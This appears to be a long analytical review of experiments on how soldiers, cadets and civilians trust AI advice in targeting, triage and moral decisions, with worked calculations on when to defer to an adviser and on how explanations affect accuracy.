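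Participants might also be trusting human advice too much. If AI and human recommendations were both sound half the time, and participants approved 50% of the strikes AI recommended and 60% of those an intelligence officer recommended, the gap would look like aversion to AI. But the excess approvals would come from overtrusting the officer. There is no reason to treat the higher rate as correct when a bad approval kills civilians.

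The same point limits the finding that there was no evidence of automation bias. Participants did not defer to AI more than to people, which challenges the widespread assumption, noted by Shereshevsky, that commanders will approve AI targets without scrutiny. But they could have approved fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice and still approved too many. Approval rates also don't show what a person would have decided without advice, unlike the answers that Kahn and colleagues collected before and after people received advice.

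### Revenge, politics and certainty

According to the reader's summary on Schneier's blog, participants were more likely to approve a strike if they felt more vengeful towards the adversary, were men or were politically conservative. Technological literacy was related to how certain participants were of their decisions.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign these characteristics, so the results don't show that vengefulness caused people to approve strikes. Vengeful participants may also have been more likely to have fought recently or lost a friend. They may have approved more strikes whoever supplied the intelligence, so their higher approval rate doesn't show that they trusted AI more. To connect vengefulness with aversion to AI, researchers would have to show that the gap in approval rates between AI and human advice was larger or smaller among vengeful participants than among others.

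Certainty is just as easy to misread. Someone who understands technology may have good reason to be confident in a judgement about an AI recommendation, or may just be comfortable using computers. An army that wants calibrated trust needs to know whether people are right more often when they are more certain.

If the link with revenge holds in actual targeting, though, changing the software may do little to weaken it. A commander who wants to strike can find support in an analyst's report as easily as in a program's output, and more evidence may only give her more to cite in favor of striking.

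### From one study to a targeting process

Shereshevsky warns that this is "a single study with clear limitations" and calls for caution about its findings. The contrast with the West Point result is another reason for caution. The two results may still be compatible, because the cadets identified aircraft while the Israelis approved attacks, and because the West Point study was too small to rule out a moderate preference for either source.

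Another of Schneier's commenters suggested that the Israeli participants may have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. He had in mind reports that operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The term "military personnel" also covers many people other than the commanders who approve strikes.

The choice between an AI and a human source may be artificial. Israel's military, the IDF, says that an analyst always identifies the target, that data tools can't be the sole basis for doing so, and that an operational commander separately decides whether to strike. By this account, which is the military's defence of its own conduct, the commander never receives a recommendation from software alone, only an analyst's recommendation that software has helped to produce. A commander who would be wary of advice labelled as AI may be less wary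 of the same advice under an analyst's name. The caution seen in the experiment would then have to come from the analyst, who sees the software's output first and may be under pressure to supply targets.

The number of recommendations may matter more than the approval rate. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved 60% of the human-led recommendations, they would order 60 strikes. If aversion to AI led them to approve only 10% of the AI's recommendations, they would still order 1,825. To keep the total at 60, they would have to reject more than 99.6% of the AI's recommendations.

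Shereshevsky is concerned here with lawful strikes. The law allows armed forces to attack legitimate targets but does not require it, and they have often held back partly because they could not find and hit them all. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that use a DSS, such as presuming a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. The first rule would formalise something like the participants' own greater reluctance to act on AI advice when many civilians were at risk, and would also bind commanders who felt no such reluctance. Shereshevsky acknowledges that such rules could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians, and that it is unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these systems.

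## What explanations change

People call four different things an explanation: evidence about the target, the factors that a model weighted, a confidence figure, and a record of past performance. The source data that the Israeli participants saw was the first kind. Each kind lets an officer check something different. An explanation can also make her trust a system more without helping her decide when to follow it.

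### One launcher, four explanations

Suppose software labels a vehicle beside a barn as a mobile missile launcher. The officer deciding what to do might see any of the following (the details are invented).

| Explanation | What the officer sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | A drone photograph, taken at 06:10, of a long vehicle carrying a tube | Whether the tube is really a launch tube |
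| **Factors** | A chart of what produced the label: 50% distance to a known missile base, 30% the tube, 20% the vehicle's length | Whether the software relied on something sensible |
| **Confidence figure** | "Launcher: 87%" | Whether the software scores this as a clear case or a doubtful one |
| **Record** | Of 400 vehicles that the software labelled as launchers in tests, 292 were launchers | How often such labels have been right |

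The photograph lets her disagree with the label without knowing anything about the model. If she grew up on a farm, she may recognise the tube as a grain auger. She couldn't learn that from the chart of factors, but the chart would show her that the software might label almost any long vehicle near the base as a launcher. Even if the factors were sensible, the label could still be wrong.

The software's confidence figure can conflict with its test record. It gives this label 87%, but only 73% of its launcher labels in tests were right. If it usually gives launcher labels about 87%, it is overconfident and she should rely on the record, provided the test conditions resembled a muddy farmyard. The sentence about testing that swayed the West Point cadets was a crude version of such a record.

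A human analyst can offer all four. He can show her the photograph, say what convinced him and how sure he is, and point to his past assessments. His account of his own reasoning may be wrong too.

Many explanations give reasons only for the recommended answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people naturally want to know why one answer is better than another. The officer needs to know why the vehicle is a launcher and not a farm machine. The vehicle's length and tube fit both, so they should do little to persuade her that it's a launcher.

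### What a useful explanation has to do

A useful explanation should raise acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. In another invented example, the officer sees 100 launcher labels in bad weather, 60 right and 40 wrong.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her trust rating, out of 10** | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **Right labels accepted, out of 60** | 42 | 45 | 48 |
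| **Wrong labels accepted, out of 40** | 12 | 22 | 8 |
| **All labels accepted** | 54 | 67 | 56 |
| **Correct decisions** | 70 | 63 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the officer's trust but lowers her accuracy. She accepts three more correct labels but also ten more wrong ones, each of which could lead to a strike on a farmer. The useful explanation leaves her trust rating unchanged and barely changes how many labels she accepts. A researcher who measured only trust or acceptance would therefore recommend the persuasive explanation over the useful one.

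The change in accuracy is:

Change in accuracy = *q* × Δ(right) − (1 − *q*) × Δ(wrong)

Here *q* is the share of advice that is right, and the two Δ terms are the changes in acceptance of right and wrong advice. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 5 percentage points and of wrong advice by 25, so accuracy changes by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 25 = −7 points.

Accuracy can also rise when an explanation fails the test. If 90 labels in 100 were right, and an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels by 10 percentage points, accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. The officer would be no better at spotting errors, and an order to follow the software more often would have had the same effect. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a similar problem in earlier research on tasks such as medical diagnosis. People with explained AI advice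 did better than people alone, but in every case the AI alone would have done better still.

### Imagery analysts and fuller explanations

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) tested explanations on analysts with a background in imagery. Hood worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, and did the research as a fellow at the National Intelligence University in 2020–21. He recruited 75 analysts and asked them to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. The 47 who finished had about eight years of experience on average.

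An AI agent gave a count for each image. About half the analysts saw only that count. The others saw estimates from six models and a dense table of statistics, including two measures of how well each model fitted its data. They also learned how to pick the best-fitting model. In Hood's example, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars.

Analysts with the fuller explanation were more accurate, with counts off by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. But they did not clearly rely on the AI more. Hood measured reliance as the distance between an analyst's count and the AI's. This distance averaged 5.0 with the fuller explanation and 6.0 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure is also imperfect, because an analyst who ignored the AI but counted well would have a count close to the AI's whenever the AI was nearly right.

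Hood writes in his summary that participants reported relying more on explained advice but did not rely on it more in practice. His detailed results contradict the claim about reported reliance. In the imagery experiment, analysts with the fuller explanation reported slightly less reliance, 3.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.7. In a second experiment, his tables attach the same two averages to opposite groups. Reported reliance therefore changed with the explanation, though the direction is uncertain, while measured reliance did not change.

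Hood suggests that the analysts with the fuller explanation were more accurate because they worked harder. That is plausible, because anyone who sees estimates of both 4 and 26 cars has a good reason to count them herself. The table may have helped by showing that the models disagreed, even if nobody understood the statistics.

The study can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Hood invented the AI's output, and its counts varied at random around the true number, so an analyst couldn't have used the table to work out which counts to believe.

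### Letting people choose

For the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors, who counted errors in written passages. He let half of them choose between brief advice and the fuller explanation, and assigned the rest to one or the other. Just over two-thirds of those with a choice preferred the brief version. The table shows how far off their counts were on average.

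| | Brief advice | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **No choice** | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| **Choice** | 3.4 | 3.5 |

People who chose brief advice did much better than people who were assigned it, and nearly as well as those assigned the fuller explanation. Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more than the amount of explanation.

The dropout rates make this hard to judge. Of the 62 people with a choice, 55 finished the task, compared with 28 of the 62 without one. The accuracy figures may therefore compare different kinds of people, and those with a choice also picked which of the two formats they used. The gap in completion is better evidence because Hood decided at random who got a choice. It suggests that having a choice kept people engaged. That effect may matter less for an officer on watch, who can't quit the task.

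Hood also found that changing the format of advice can affect reliance without adding information. In an experiment, 157 online participants played film producers, and Hood led some to feel like novices and others to feel like experts. Those led to feel like novices accepted about 17% more of the AI's recommendations when the advice switched after the practice round from words such as "likely" to percentages, or the reverse. Those led to feel like experts showed no clear change.

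### Players who overlooked good advice

An earlier study, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), found that explanations persuaded only some people. Researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, recruited 529 paid online workers, not soldiers, to play a game called the Diner's Dilemma.

In the game, three diners split every bill equally, and each orders a hot dog or a lobster. If all three order hot dogs, each gets 20 points. A player who orders the only lobster gets 24, but if everyone orders lobster, each gets about 13. The player's two companions were computer programs that usually copied her previous order but sometimes ordered the other dish. She had to work out their habits over three games of more than 50 rounds each. Whenever she moved the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended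 a dish.

The Guru came in versions with different amounts of error. The best version recommended the optimal dish in only 78% of rounds, because even flawless calculation could not reveal the companions' habits at the start. The worst version recommended it in 60%. Players chose the optimal dish 59% of the time, so on average they would have done at least as well following even the worst version.

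Players followed the advice in only 33% of rounds. The Army Research Laboratory's press release *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) says that two-thirds of decisions disagreed with the AI. That figure covers all versions of the Guru, including the inaccurate ones. Because someone who ignored the advice would still match it about half the time by chance, the figure probably also includes rounds in which players never looked at it, which makes "overlook" a better description than "reject".

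Self-assessed skill helps explain this. Players who said beforehand that they knew this kind of game well followed the Guru less, although they reported trusting it more. They also scored worse on a test of the rules and made fewer optimal choices. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have thought the advice was good but believed they could do better, or may have claimed to trust it out of politeness.

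Some players saw an explanation, a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish. Overall, it did not change how often players followed the advice. Among the quarter who claimed the least familiarity with the game, it raised that rate from about 30% to 40%. Among the quarter who claimed the most familiarity, it lowered awareness of what was happening in the game.

The researchers call this loss of awareness automation bias. But these players did not follow the advice more often, so the chart may just have distracted them. The increase among the least familiar players doesn't show that the explanation was useful either, because the researchers did not report it separately for right and wrong advice.

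Making players do some of the work came closer to producing calibrated trust than the chart did. In one version, players had to estimate their companions' habits and enter the figures before the Guru gave any recommendation. These players followed the advice less when the Guru was less accurate, while players with the automatic version followed it about as often whether or not its accuracy dropped. Entering the figures may have helped players notice when a recommendation didn't fit their estimates.

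Later research also found that people often don't look for explanations. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes a study in which only half the participants sought an explanation, and participants were less likely to seek one when the adviser was an AI. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) concludes from previous experiments that explanations help in some cases and harm in others, depending partly on the person's expertise and the explanation's format. It argues against showing everyone the same kind of explanation.

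### Agreement and trust in medical triage

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in decisions about which casualty to treat. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work as part of a program on AI for problems where experts disagree, such as combat triage. The participants were 263 civilians without medical training, most of them recruited on Reddit.

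Each participant chose between casualties, then saw the choice a fictional AI had made in a similar case and rated their trust in it. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically, and a third had none. When the AI had made the same kind of choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The odds for the group with no explanation were 0.64 times those for the group with the button, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

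In Smith and colleagues' study, explanations appear to have had a greater effect on participants who disagreed with the AI than on those who agreed, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Having an explanation behind the button raised the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, among participants who disagreed, and by a factor of 1 / (0.64 × 1.41), or about 1.1, among those who agreed. These estimates don't support the paper's conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI.

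The evidence is firmer that people trusted an AI that chose as they would have. Agreement is a poor guide to reliability, because an officer who has misread a photograph will trust software that makes the same mistake. The experiment could not measure such errors because it used dilemmas without a right answer.

### When there is no time to explain

Some military writers doubt that explanations can keep up with advanced AI. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that such systems will propose plans no human would have considered, and that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. The most valuable advice would then be the hardest to explain before a commander has to act. In their example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that experts first took for a mistake but that proved decisive.

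They also warn that a system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They compare this to a parent who explains the presents under the tree with a story about Santa Claus. Checking such an explanation takes time. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions to question the AI's logic.

This is a serious objection to relying on explanations of a model's reasoning, but an officer can check evidence and test records without understanding that reasoning. She can look at the photograph of the supposed launcher. Before the war, when there is more time, testers can compare thousands of earlier labels with what the vehicles turned out to be.

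Hill and Blair propose checks of this kind, in which several independently developed systems would work on the same problem, much as artillery crews compare separate calculations before firing. If the answers agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they conflicted, a human would investigate.

Agreement between systems is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree in 82% of cases, and about 99% of those shared answers will be right. If they always make the same errors, their shared answers will be right only 90% of the time, the same as one system alone. Systems that draw on the same outdated target database could easily make the same errors.

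A track record is also much easier to build for launchers than for campaign plans. An army can test software on many vehicles, and AlphaGo could play a huge number of games with a clear winner, but a commander carries out a plan for a given war only once. Hill and Blair recall that General Sherman expected Grant's 1863 plan for taking Vicksburg to fail, but went along with it because he knew and trusted Grant. A new system has no such history with its commander. Good results in simulations would help only to the extent that the simulations resembled the war. A commander who can't check the evidence, the record or the reasoning has little basis for trusting the plan, even if she fears that an enemy with similar software will act faster.

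## Advice on moral choices and on whether to shoot

An air-defence officer can find out how often an adviser is right about whether an aircraft is hostile, because that is a question of fact. But whether to shoot it down when the wreckage will fall on a village is partly a moral question. Two advisers could agree on every fact, including how many people live there, and still give opposite recommendations because they disagree about how much risk soldiers should bear to spare civilians. The officer can't use a test record to decide which of them to believe, because there are no agreed right answers to score them against.

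She can still check some of the advice, such as the number of villagers. The law also settles some questions, such as whether she may attack civilians deliberately, but leaves others to her judgement, as it did for the Israeli participants when a strike put civilians at risk. Beyond that, trusting a moral adviser means being willing to share its values. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) calls this moral trust and distinguishes it from epistemic trust, which is reliance on an adviser's better perception, experience or reasoning.

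### Three months with a robot adviser

Tossell and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, in a strategic studies course. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot assistant and the other 21 to a human one.

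At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| **2** | Most of the soldiers, a minority of civilians | 6 million |
| **3** | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| **4** | Most of the civilians, a minority of soldiers | 5 million |
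| **5** | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Cadets first chose an option without advice. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant choosing option 5, where only civilians die, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant choosing option 1, and they chose a third time. Both recommendations came as text, even for cadets who had worked with the robot.

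| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed their choice after the first recommendation** | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| **Of those, changed again after the second** | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| **Median option at each stage** | 2, then 3, then 2 | 2, then 3, then 1 |

When the advice was 5, the median choice moved from 2 to 3, a third of the way toward the advice. People typically give about the same weight to advice on numerical estimates, although the steps between these options are not equal.

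The groups were too small to show that the robot and the human were equally persuasive. The difference between them was one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so one adviser could have been much more persuasive than the other. Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the two effects were equivalent to within 0.75 of a point on the five-point scale, but they report no result for that test. Their conclusion that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as humans is therefore too strong. The human adviser may also have made little impression. After three months, one cadet wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the assistant's official name.

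Some of the changes may have had causes other than moral persuasion. One cadet wrote of following the assistant's "request of minimizing death", which sounds more like obeying the instructions for an exercise than being persuaded. Others might have changed their choices without advice, but the study had no group that received no advice to test this.

### Did the cadets return to their own values?

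Tossell and colleagues call the movement back towards protecting civilians a "moral rebound" and suggest that people reassert their own values after an AI has influenced them. But the second recommendation told cadets to protect civilians, so cadets who simply followed the latest advice would have given the same answers. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would have distinguished between the two explanations.

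The researchers also report that 14 of the 30 cadets who changed position after the first recommendation did not end where they had started, and describe this as integrating the advice. But only one cadet in the whole study ended closer to the first recommendation than they had begun, while 19 ended more protective of civilians. Almost all of the 14 must therefore have moved past their starting point towards the second recommendation, so the first had hardly any lasting effect.

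An officer should trust a factual adviser less if it reverses itself without new data, for example by labelling an aircraft hostile and then civilian a minute later. The cadets may not have seen the two moral recommendations as contradictory in that way, since each reflected something that matters in war.

### What cadets said about the robot's moral authority

The study did not ask cadets to rate their trust, so trust can be compared with behaviour only through what they wrote. After the first recommendation, about half of each group changed their choice, but only 8 of the 41 cadets with the robot and 3 of the 21 with the human mentioned trusting, distrusting or deferring to their adviser.

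Several cadets denied that the robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice, and so trusted its information but not its moral judgment. One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none in that group questioned his ability to reason about morality.

A cadet can distrust the robot's morals and still act on its recommendation, because the reason for the recommendation makes sense whoever gives it. Many cadets who changed their choice explained that the new one meant fewer deaths, and no more than 8% of explanations at either stage said the cadet was just following the adviser. It may also be that most of the distrustful cadets never changed their choice. Tossell and colleagues do not compare the distrustful cadets' choices with those of the other cadets, so the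 study can't show how closely trust and behaviour matched in individual cadets.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of advice, in the form of labels from vision AI that detects and classifies objects on a screen. The Australian Army funded the study, and the participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Most were in their third year, and four had combat experience.

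Each trainee played a gunner who protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a remote weapon from 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and either clicked to shoot the stranger who appeared or let the clip finish. This was a conjoint experiment that measured the decision to shoot instead of a trust rating.

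| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | A stranger leaves a cabin and approaches a colleague | A stranger walks past a colleague |
| **Object carried** | Rifle or camera | Gun or phone |
| **Appearance** | Military or civilian clothing | Man or woman |
| **AI label** | Correct, incorrect or none | Correct, incorrect or none |

Unlike the cadets' dilemma, this task had right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues judged decisions by the law of war and the rules of engagement. Trainees should shoot the person with a weapon and spare the person with a camera or phone. The labels gave advice on the facts that a lawful decision depended on.

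The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. They again found no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **No label** | 78.2% | 66.7% |
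| **Incorrect label** | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The Army paper presents these figures as results for the cabin setting alone, but they average to the overall accuracy in each round (77.6% and 69.4%), so they must cover both settings.

### Independence, a weak treatment or too few trainees?

The sample was too small to show that the labels made no difference. With clear footage, trainees made about 216 decisions under each kind of label, so the difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect labels has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Correct labels could therefore have improved accuracy by 10 points compared with incorrect ones. The margin is about 12 points for the blurred footage, where labels were most likely to matter, because the researchers tested half as many people in that round. An earlier pilot study by the same team suggested that labels do have some influence.

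The trainees also had little reason to rely on the labels. When one appeared, it was as likely to be wrong as right, and the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be incorrect. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. It was sensible to ignore such unreliable labels, and the trainees who did so might have behaved differently with software that was right 90% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend a reliability of 80% for future experiments. Some trainees also found the clips slow, which gave them plenty of time to look for themselves.

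Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees preferred to trust their own eyes, but they often mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. In the model of the clear cabin clips, when a stranger in military clothing had an incorrect label, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if he carried the rifle and a 32% chance if he carried the camera. With blurred footage, these chances fell to 87% and 20%.

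The Army paper nevertheless describes the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger. For the clear footage, it reports 69% accuracy when the right decision was to shoot and 96% when it was to hold fire. The second figure can't be right as described, because the trainees shot so many people with cameras. The figures make sense if they describe the trainees' decisions instead, so that 69% of the shots were at armed people and 96% of the decisions to hold fire spared unarmed ones. To reach the overall accuracy of 77.6%, trainees must then have fired in about 68% of clips:

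0.68 × 68.9% + 0.32 × 96.1% ≈ 77.6%

On this reading, about 48% of the clips showed an armed person, which is consistent with a design in which half did. The trainees shot about 41% of the unarmed people and about 97% of the armed ones. When the footage was blurred, they shot about half of the unarmed people. If they were acting independently of the AI, this led to many simulated deaths that accurate labels might have prevented.

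The trainees rarely realised this. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. They also thought the labels had influenced them more than the results show. In the blurred round, they said that correct labels had helped in 38% of cases and that incorrect ones had harmed their decisions in 45%. By contrast, Tossell's cadets seldom credited their adviser when they changed their choices.

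### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Its participants were not military. The first experiment had 135 students, mostly women, and the second had 423 adults recruited online in the United States.

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed. They then answered again and decided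 whether to fire a missile.

The robot's responses were random and unrelated to the photographs. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. When it agreed, almost nobody changed their answer.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
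| **Loss** | 18.3 points | 23.7 points |

Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points in the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, so the loss over all rounds would be about half as large. It fell because participants were usually right at first. Their initial answers were right 72% of the time, so a robot that disagreed at random would be wrong in about 72% of the disagreements.

The participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, and those who reversed had been less confident (among the students, an average of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers). They also resisted changing a target from civilian to enemy more than from enemy to civilian, which fits the prediction that people are more cautious about advice to do harm.

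It is harder to say whether they were unreasonable. The robot had told them it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and it agreed with them in the practice round. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and someone who believes that has good reason to switch. The belief was wrong, so this was overtrust, but they had little chance to correct it because they never learned whether any answer was right.

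Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so the experiments can't show whether people rely more on machines than on humans.

### Why one group deferred and the other did not

The labels had no detectable effect on the Australian trainees, while most of the Americans deferred to the robot. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues |
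|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Trainee officers | Students and online adults |
| **Evidence** | On screen for up to 20 seconds | Symbol gone in under a second |
| **Accuracy without advice** | 78% clear, 67% blurred | 72% and 65% |
| **Confidence** | Usually sure they were right | About 55 out of 100 |
| **First answer before advice** | No | Yes |
| **Adviser** | Text label | Humanoid robot or simpler machine |

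Commitment to an earlier answer can't account for the difference. If people defend their earlier answers, the Americans should have resisted more than the Australians, who made no decision before the labels appeared. The robot's body doesn't explain it either, since students gave way about as often to a robot on a screen as to one in the room. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box and in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid.

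Military training may have helped. The West Point cadets also resisted most wrong advice, but they too could check it against a picture. Nobody appears to have given soldiers the vanishing-symbol task or shown students the Australian clips, so the effect of training cannot yet be separated from the effect of the task.

The best explanation is how confident people were in what they saw. The two groups were about equally accurate without advice, but the Americans knew they were partly guessing, while the Australians felt sure even when they were about to shoot someone holding a camera. Blurring the footage made the trainees less accurate but didn't make them doubt themselves, which may be why it didn't lead them to use the labels. They could also see the object, so they could catch the AI's mistakes. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning about incorrect labels caused the distrust, but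 Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning about itself and people followed it anyway, so a warning may have little effect until people can see an error.

Tossell's cadets had all the relevant numbers, so missing facts gave them no reason to defer, but they could still be unsure which deaths were worse. One cadet moved towards fewer total deaths but stopped short of option 5, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Neither better sensors nor a longer test record for the robot would have resolved that cadet's doubt.

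## How much weight advice deserves, and how to bring trust into line with it

When an officer and her adviser disagree about a fact, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, she should usually side with whichever of them is more often right in such cases. A short calculation makes this rule exact and shows when it fails. It also gives a standard for judging whether she relies on advice too much or too little, which can't be determined just from how often she switches to the adviser's answer.

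### When officer and adviser disagree

Suppose the officer in the air-defence post identifies aircraft correctly with probability *h*, and her adviser does so with probability *a*. There are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong when she is. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The chance that the adviser is right and she is wrong is *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is *h*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, therefore:

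P(adviser is right) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

West Point cadets identified 77% of their practice aircraft correctly. With that figure as *h*, the formula gives these results for three advisers:

| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement | Her accuracy if she never switches | If she switches in half of disagreements | If she always switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
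| **90%** | 73% | 77% | 83.5% | 90% |
| **70%** | 41% | 77% | 73.5% | 70% |
| **50%** | 23% | 77% | 63.5% | 50% |

The adviser is the better choice exactly when *a* is greater than *h*. Switching half the time is never the best policy, although it may feel like a fair compromise.

Time pressure would probably lower her accuracy. If it fell to 60%, the adviser who is right 70% of the time would be right in 61% of their disagreements, so she should start following the adviser's advice.

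Her accuracy also varies from one aircraft to the next. Suppose she is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, the two are equally common, and the adviser is right 90% of the time in both. If she keeps her own answer in clear weather and takes the adviser's in fog, she will be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the adviser alone and 77.5% for her alone. This works only if she knows when she is likely to be wrong. The Australian trainees who felt surer of themselves with blurred footage than with clear footage would have chosen badly between their own answers and the adviser's.

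### Errors in common

An officer and her software often make the same mistakes, for example because both depend on one poor radar. Let *c* be the chance that both are wrong about the same aircraft. The formula becomes:

P(adviser is right) = (1 − *h* − *c*) / [(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) − 2*c*]

If the officer is right 77% of the time, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong, *c*, is 2.3%. If *c* is 8% instead, they disagree about 17% of aircraft rather than 28%, and the adviser is right in 88% of those disagreements rather than 73%. For an adviser that is right 70% of the time, raising *c* from 6.9%, the value for independent errors, to 15% lowers its chance of being right in a disagreement from 41% to 35%. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for siding with the more accurate party when the two disagree.

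However, agreement becomes less reassuring, as it does between two programs that share errors. When the officer and the 90% adviser agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% if *c* is 8%.

### When a wrong strike costs more than a missed one

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. Suppose instead that shooting down a civilian aircraft is *R* times as bad as letting a hostile one through. The officer should then fire only if the odds that the aircraft is hostile are greater than *R*.

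Suppose *R* is 5, so she needs to be more than 83% sure. She thinks the aircraft is civilian, but an adviser that is right 90% of the time labels it hostile. If hostile and civilian aircraft are equally common, there is a 73% chance that it is hostile. She should hold fire, even though the adviser is probably right. She could follow the adviser against her own judgement only if it were right more than about 94% of the time.

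Now suppose she thinks the aircraft is hostile. Her own judgement makes her 77% sure, which is not enough to fire. If the 70% adviser agrees, the chance that the aircraft is hostile rises to 89% and she should fire. The advice has changed what she does without changing her identification, so a switching rate would not count this effect.

The ratio can also favour firing, because a missed attack may kill everyone on a ship. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of accidents, quote a 1991 Navy training manual that told crews who were short of time to assume that any aircraft not returning the correct electronic identification signal was an enemy. The Navy had therefore made a judgement about *R* in advance for the officer on watch.

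How much trust an alarm deserves also depends on how common real threats are. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives figures from the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missile batteries were defending American and allied forces. In the first 30 days, the batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If software that classified 99.9% of missiles and 99.9% of aircraft correctly had checked them all, it would have flagged the nine missiles and 41 aircraft, so only 18% of its alarms would have been real. A crew told that the software was 99.9% accurate could easily have believed almost every alarm.

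### What a low switching rate proves

Advice in the West Point experiment was right about half the time, so the last row of the first table applies. A well-calibrated cadet with 77% accuracy would have kept all her answers. So would an equally accurate cadet who never listened to anyone, or one who saved time by skipping the advice. All three would have scored 77% with the same low switching rate. Calibrated trust would produce a low rate under these conditions, but the cadets' low rate doesn't prove that they had it. Their response to the testing label doesn't prove it either, because the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

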